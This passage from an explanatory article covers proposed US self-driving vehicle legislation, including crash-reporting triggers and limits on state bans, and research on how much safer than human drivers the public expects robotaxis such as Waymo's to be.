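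The SELF DRIVE Act covers self-driving vehicles more broadly. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026) describes the January draft, which would require each manufacturer to have a safety case that covers how its cars handle pedestrians and cyclists. Manufacturers would also have to report serious crashes and file quarterly mileage reports, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

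FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) lists the events that would trigger a crash report under the version of the bill introduced in February. These include deaths, injuries that need hospital transport, airbag deployments and collisions with vulnerable road users. They do not include passing a stopped school bus or driving through a closed lane without hitting anything. The bill would also stop states from banning the sale or introduction of automated driving systems "in whole or in part". Courts might have to decide whether that rules out restrictions like California's.

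### How safe the public wants the cars to be

People seem to want self-driving cars to be much more than 10% safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite research by Peng Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

Waymo would meet the lower figure if people applied it to injury crashes, since the human benchmark rate is 5.6 times Waymo's. To meet the higher one, its cars could have had only about 10 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, instead of 182. That is probably impossible while other drivers keep rear-ending them. People may also accept a different level of safety in practice than they tell researchers they would, especially once they have ridden in a driverless car or seen one every day.

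Koopman also cites an early 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, in which most respondents said they were afraid of self-driving technology. We can't infer from their fear how safe the cars would have to be for it to go away, and people may be afraid without knowing any company's crash record.

There is less evidence on whether people judge a machine's unfamiliar mistakes more harshly. RAND says studies show people have little tolerance for mistakes made by machines, but doesn't name them. Koopman makes the plausible prediction that the public would have little sympathy for a robotaxi that hit a child on a sledge in a crosswalk because its training had not covered sledges, if people thought an ordinary driver would have stopped. A proper test would compare people's reactions to equally serious crashes with different causes, such as speeding and mistaking a child for a postbox, and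 vary whether a person or a computer was driving.

It would be reasonable to judge a recognition failure somewhat more harshly in software than in a human driver. If one person fails to recognise a child on a sledge, other drivers may still recognise the child, but every car running the same software may share the weakness. A mistake no human would make also suggests that the software may have other weaknesses nobody has thought to test. These are reasons to investigate and repair the fault quickly, even when the cars are safer than people on average, but they don't justify treating a child's death as worse because a computer caused it.
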